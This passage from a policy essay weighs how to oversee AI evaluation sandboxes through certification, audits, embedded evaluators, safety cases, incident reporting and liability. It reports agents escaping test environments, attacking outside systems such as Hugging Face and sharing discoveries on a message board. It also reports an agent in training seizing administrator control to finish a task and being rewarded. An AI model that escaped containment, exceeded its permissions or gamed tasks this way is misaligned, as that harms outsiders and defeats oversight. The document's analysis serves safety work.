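Approval has not prevented serious failures. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax, which staff believed was dead, to laboratories with weaker protection, potentially exposing dozens of workers. In 2015 officials discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade because its method of killing the bacteria with radiation was unreliable. In both cases the walls and filters had worked, but staff sent the anthrax out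 through an approved procedure. Agents at OpenAI also left their test environment through a service that was meant to cross its boundary.

The 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright, in southern England, is an even closer parallel. A government institute and a private vaccine maker shared the site, and investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains that both used. The occupants had discussed repairs for years without agreeing on who should pay. The government department that licensed and inspected the site was also a major customer of the institute. A later review recommended transferring regulation to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such interest.

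The American programme has a similar conflict of interest, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it and also have laboratories of their own. Each agency leads inspections of the other's laboratories to reduce this conflict, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent. AISI and CAISI could inspect each other's environments in the same way, if their governments trusted each other enough.

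The inspectors have real power. In 2007 the CDC suspended Texas A&M University's work on listed pathogens after the university failed to report that a researcher had been infected, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. But a watchdog group's public records request, rather than an inspection, had uncovered the infection.

An AI environment seems to need more frequent checks than a biological laboratory, which can rely on the same kind of filter for years. A virus doesn't look for a gap in the filter, leave instructions for other viruses or become much more capable every two months. Biologists also usually know which pathogen they are handling, whereas an evaluator may be testing a model to find out how dangerous it is.

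### Auditing the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues would examine the entire company, including its models, computers, staff and decisions. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor checks one part and draws conclusions about the whole. The risk of such errors is the strongest argument against certifying environments alone. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had no rule requiring them to stop the run. A perfect sandbox would not have fixed that, but an auditor who interviewed the staff and read their past decisions might have noticed it.

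The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Like Common Criteria's levels, they indicate how thorough the check is. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, and the last column applies the levels to evaluation environments.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | Chance of finding a faulty environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of the model; company statements | Low, since the auditor mostly trusts the company's account |
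| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some internal tests; staff interviews; logs | Fair, if the auditor picks the right test |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring; power to examine any system | Good |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records | Very good, even if the company is trying to deceive |

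Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper appeared in January 2026. Its authors hoped AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year but were unsure whether AAL-3 would be possible even in 2027. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed the open connection in Irregular's environments, because Anthropic sincerely believed it was closed.

Illinois will require developer audits from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over unredacted documents. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

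The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. If that framework barely covers evaluation sandboxes, the auditor would have little to check, as happens with a narrow security target under Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' safety claims have often been too vague to verify. The law also applies to large developers, so it would not require an audit of AISI or of a small supplier like Irregular, both of which ran environments from which agents attacked outsiders.

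### Evaluators inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work on a developer's premises with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood carried out the second over six days at OpenAI that summer. The heads of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's head has promised a continuing arrangement.

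Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators assess a developer continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would study how the developer monitors and restricts its agents and how well its models behave. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not criticism, and serious concerns would go to its board.

This arrangement suits an environment that changes every week. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI in May, when one of its teams noticed the message board, could have asked why agents were exchanging notes and whether incident staff knew. An examiner who came once a year would probably not have been there. Embedded evaluators can also follow unexpected leads, which an examiner with a list of requirements may not have time to do.

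But a few people can see only part of a large company. The METR researcher was at Anthropic in March, two months after Claude first broke into outside systems from one of Irregular's environments, but was studying something else. An evaluator inside Anthropic might never visit its suppliers. People who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions. And an outsider can't learn from a quarterly report whether a particular test was sound. Embedded evaluators could instead do some of a certifier's work by checking, between full examinations, that the environment still met its requirements.

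### A safety case for each evaluation

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made offshore oil operators write them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. No one seems to have published a proposal to require one for every dangerous-capability evaluation, but safety cases would be a natural alternative to a fixed list of requirements.

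In a safety case, the operator would explain before a test why this model could not harm outsiders from this environment. For ExploitGym, the argument might be that agents can reach only the target and the package mirror, that an agent in control of the mirror still can't reach the internet, and that staff will stop the run if either claim proves false. Each claim would need evidence, and an independent reviewer would look for gaps. A safety case can also address whether a test is worth its risk, which certification handles badly. AISI would have had to write down why it needed open internet access for Claude Mythos 5 and what would happen if the model misused that access.

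The weakness is that the people who want to run the test also write the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI evaluator under pressure to finish before a model's release could make the same mistake.

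Writing a full case for every test would also take a lot of time. An operator could save much of that time by citing a certificate as evidence for the parts of the environment that stay the same, and writing new arguments only for the new model and tasks.

### Incident reports and liability

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators can learn from faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist. Nearly everything in the profile tried out above came from incident disclosures, most of them voluntary.

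From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of learning of them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deadline would not have helped much in July, because the delay came before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI announced the intrusion the day after it realised this.

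The effect of a reporting rule also depends on how it defines an incident. California's law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused neither. The law's separate category for models that deceive their developers might cover some of the agents' behaviour. A reporting rule for evaluation environments would be more useful if it also covered near misses, such as the message board in May. But Brundage and colleagues warn that bad publicity gives companies a reason to hide incidents, so companies might disclose more in confidential reports to an investigator than in public ones.

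Under a liability rule, each operator would choose its own precautions and pay for the damage if they failed. An operator knows its environment better than an inspector does, and might spend the money on a second barrier instead of a certificate. Insurers could require their own examinations before covering risky tests. Nobody appears to have worked out this argument for evaluation environments specifically.

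Liability would work poorly in cases like the 2026 incidents, where some victims did not know who had attacked them and others had not noticed an attack. People can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about, so liability depends on honest reporting, but the risk of being sued discourages it. Illinois does not let private parties sue under its new law, though victims may have claims under ordinary negligence law. A small evaluator could also never pay for a major disaster, so the threat of damages would not make it careful enough.

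### Whether to work on the model instead

A certified environment protects outsiders only while a model is inside it, whereas a model that doesn't attack strangers is safer everywhere, including in training runs and when customers use it. No one seems to have published this as an argument against certifying environments, though the UN's scientific panel came close when it put more weight on training methods than on security lapses.

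The best evidence for it is that attacks on infrastructure dropped when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. With the setup from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the tendency to attack could also fall to less than 1% of its level under plainer research prompts. Codex can have a second model review risky actions before they run, and OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

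OpenAI also found causes that it could fix in training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified time on a test website, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly. It received a reward for this. Fixing such tasks should make later models less inclined to force their way past obstacles, which examining a test environment would not do.

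Developers should do this work, but it can't replace containment in tests that remove safeguards. An evaluator measuring what ordinary Codex users can do should leave the Codex protections in place. But a thief with a stolen model would write a different prompt and harness, so testing what the thief could do means removing those protections, including the one that produced the 99% reduction. AISI describes internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models.

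Some protections may still allow accurate measurement. An instruction to attack only the assigned target needn't make a model worse at attacking it, and OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex. But OpenAI's account of the experiment does not report how much the Codex setup changed ExploitGym scores. If the model solved far fewer tasks in that setup, evaluators could not use it to measure the model's full ability.

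Even a 99% reduction may be too small for a large test. Suppose one run in 20 would attack outside infrastructure under a plain prompt. A 99% reduction would lower that to one in 2,000, but an evaluation with 10,000 runs would still produce five attacks on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. For a 95% chance of no attacks, the rate would have to fall to about one in 195,000, nearly 10,000 times lower than under the plain prompt. In July a single agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others through the message board, so a few attacks could have been enough.

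An evaluator also can't assume that a new model will be as restrained as its predecessor. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own simulation, so newer models don't always behave worse.

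AISI ran that test safely by using other AI models to simulate the computers and websites, so the agent's actions affected no real systems. This is a good way to study whether a model would attack, but it is less useful for measuring whether an attack would succeed, because the simulating model may not correctly predict how a real program would respond to an exploit.

OpenAI still considers strong sandboxes necessary for research. A developer can't tell whether its alignment training has worked until it tests the new model, so the test environment must contain the model if the training has failed.
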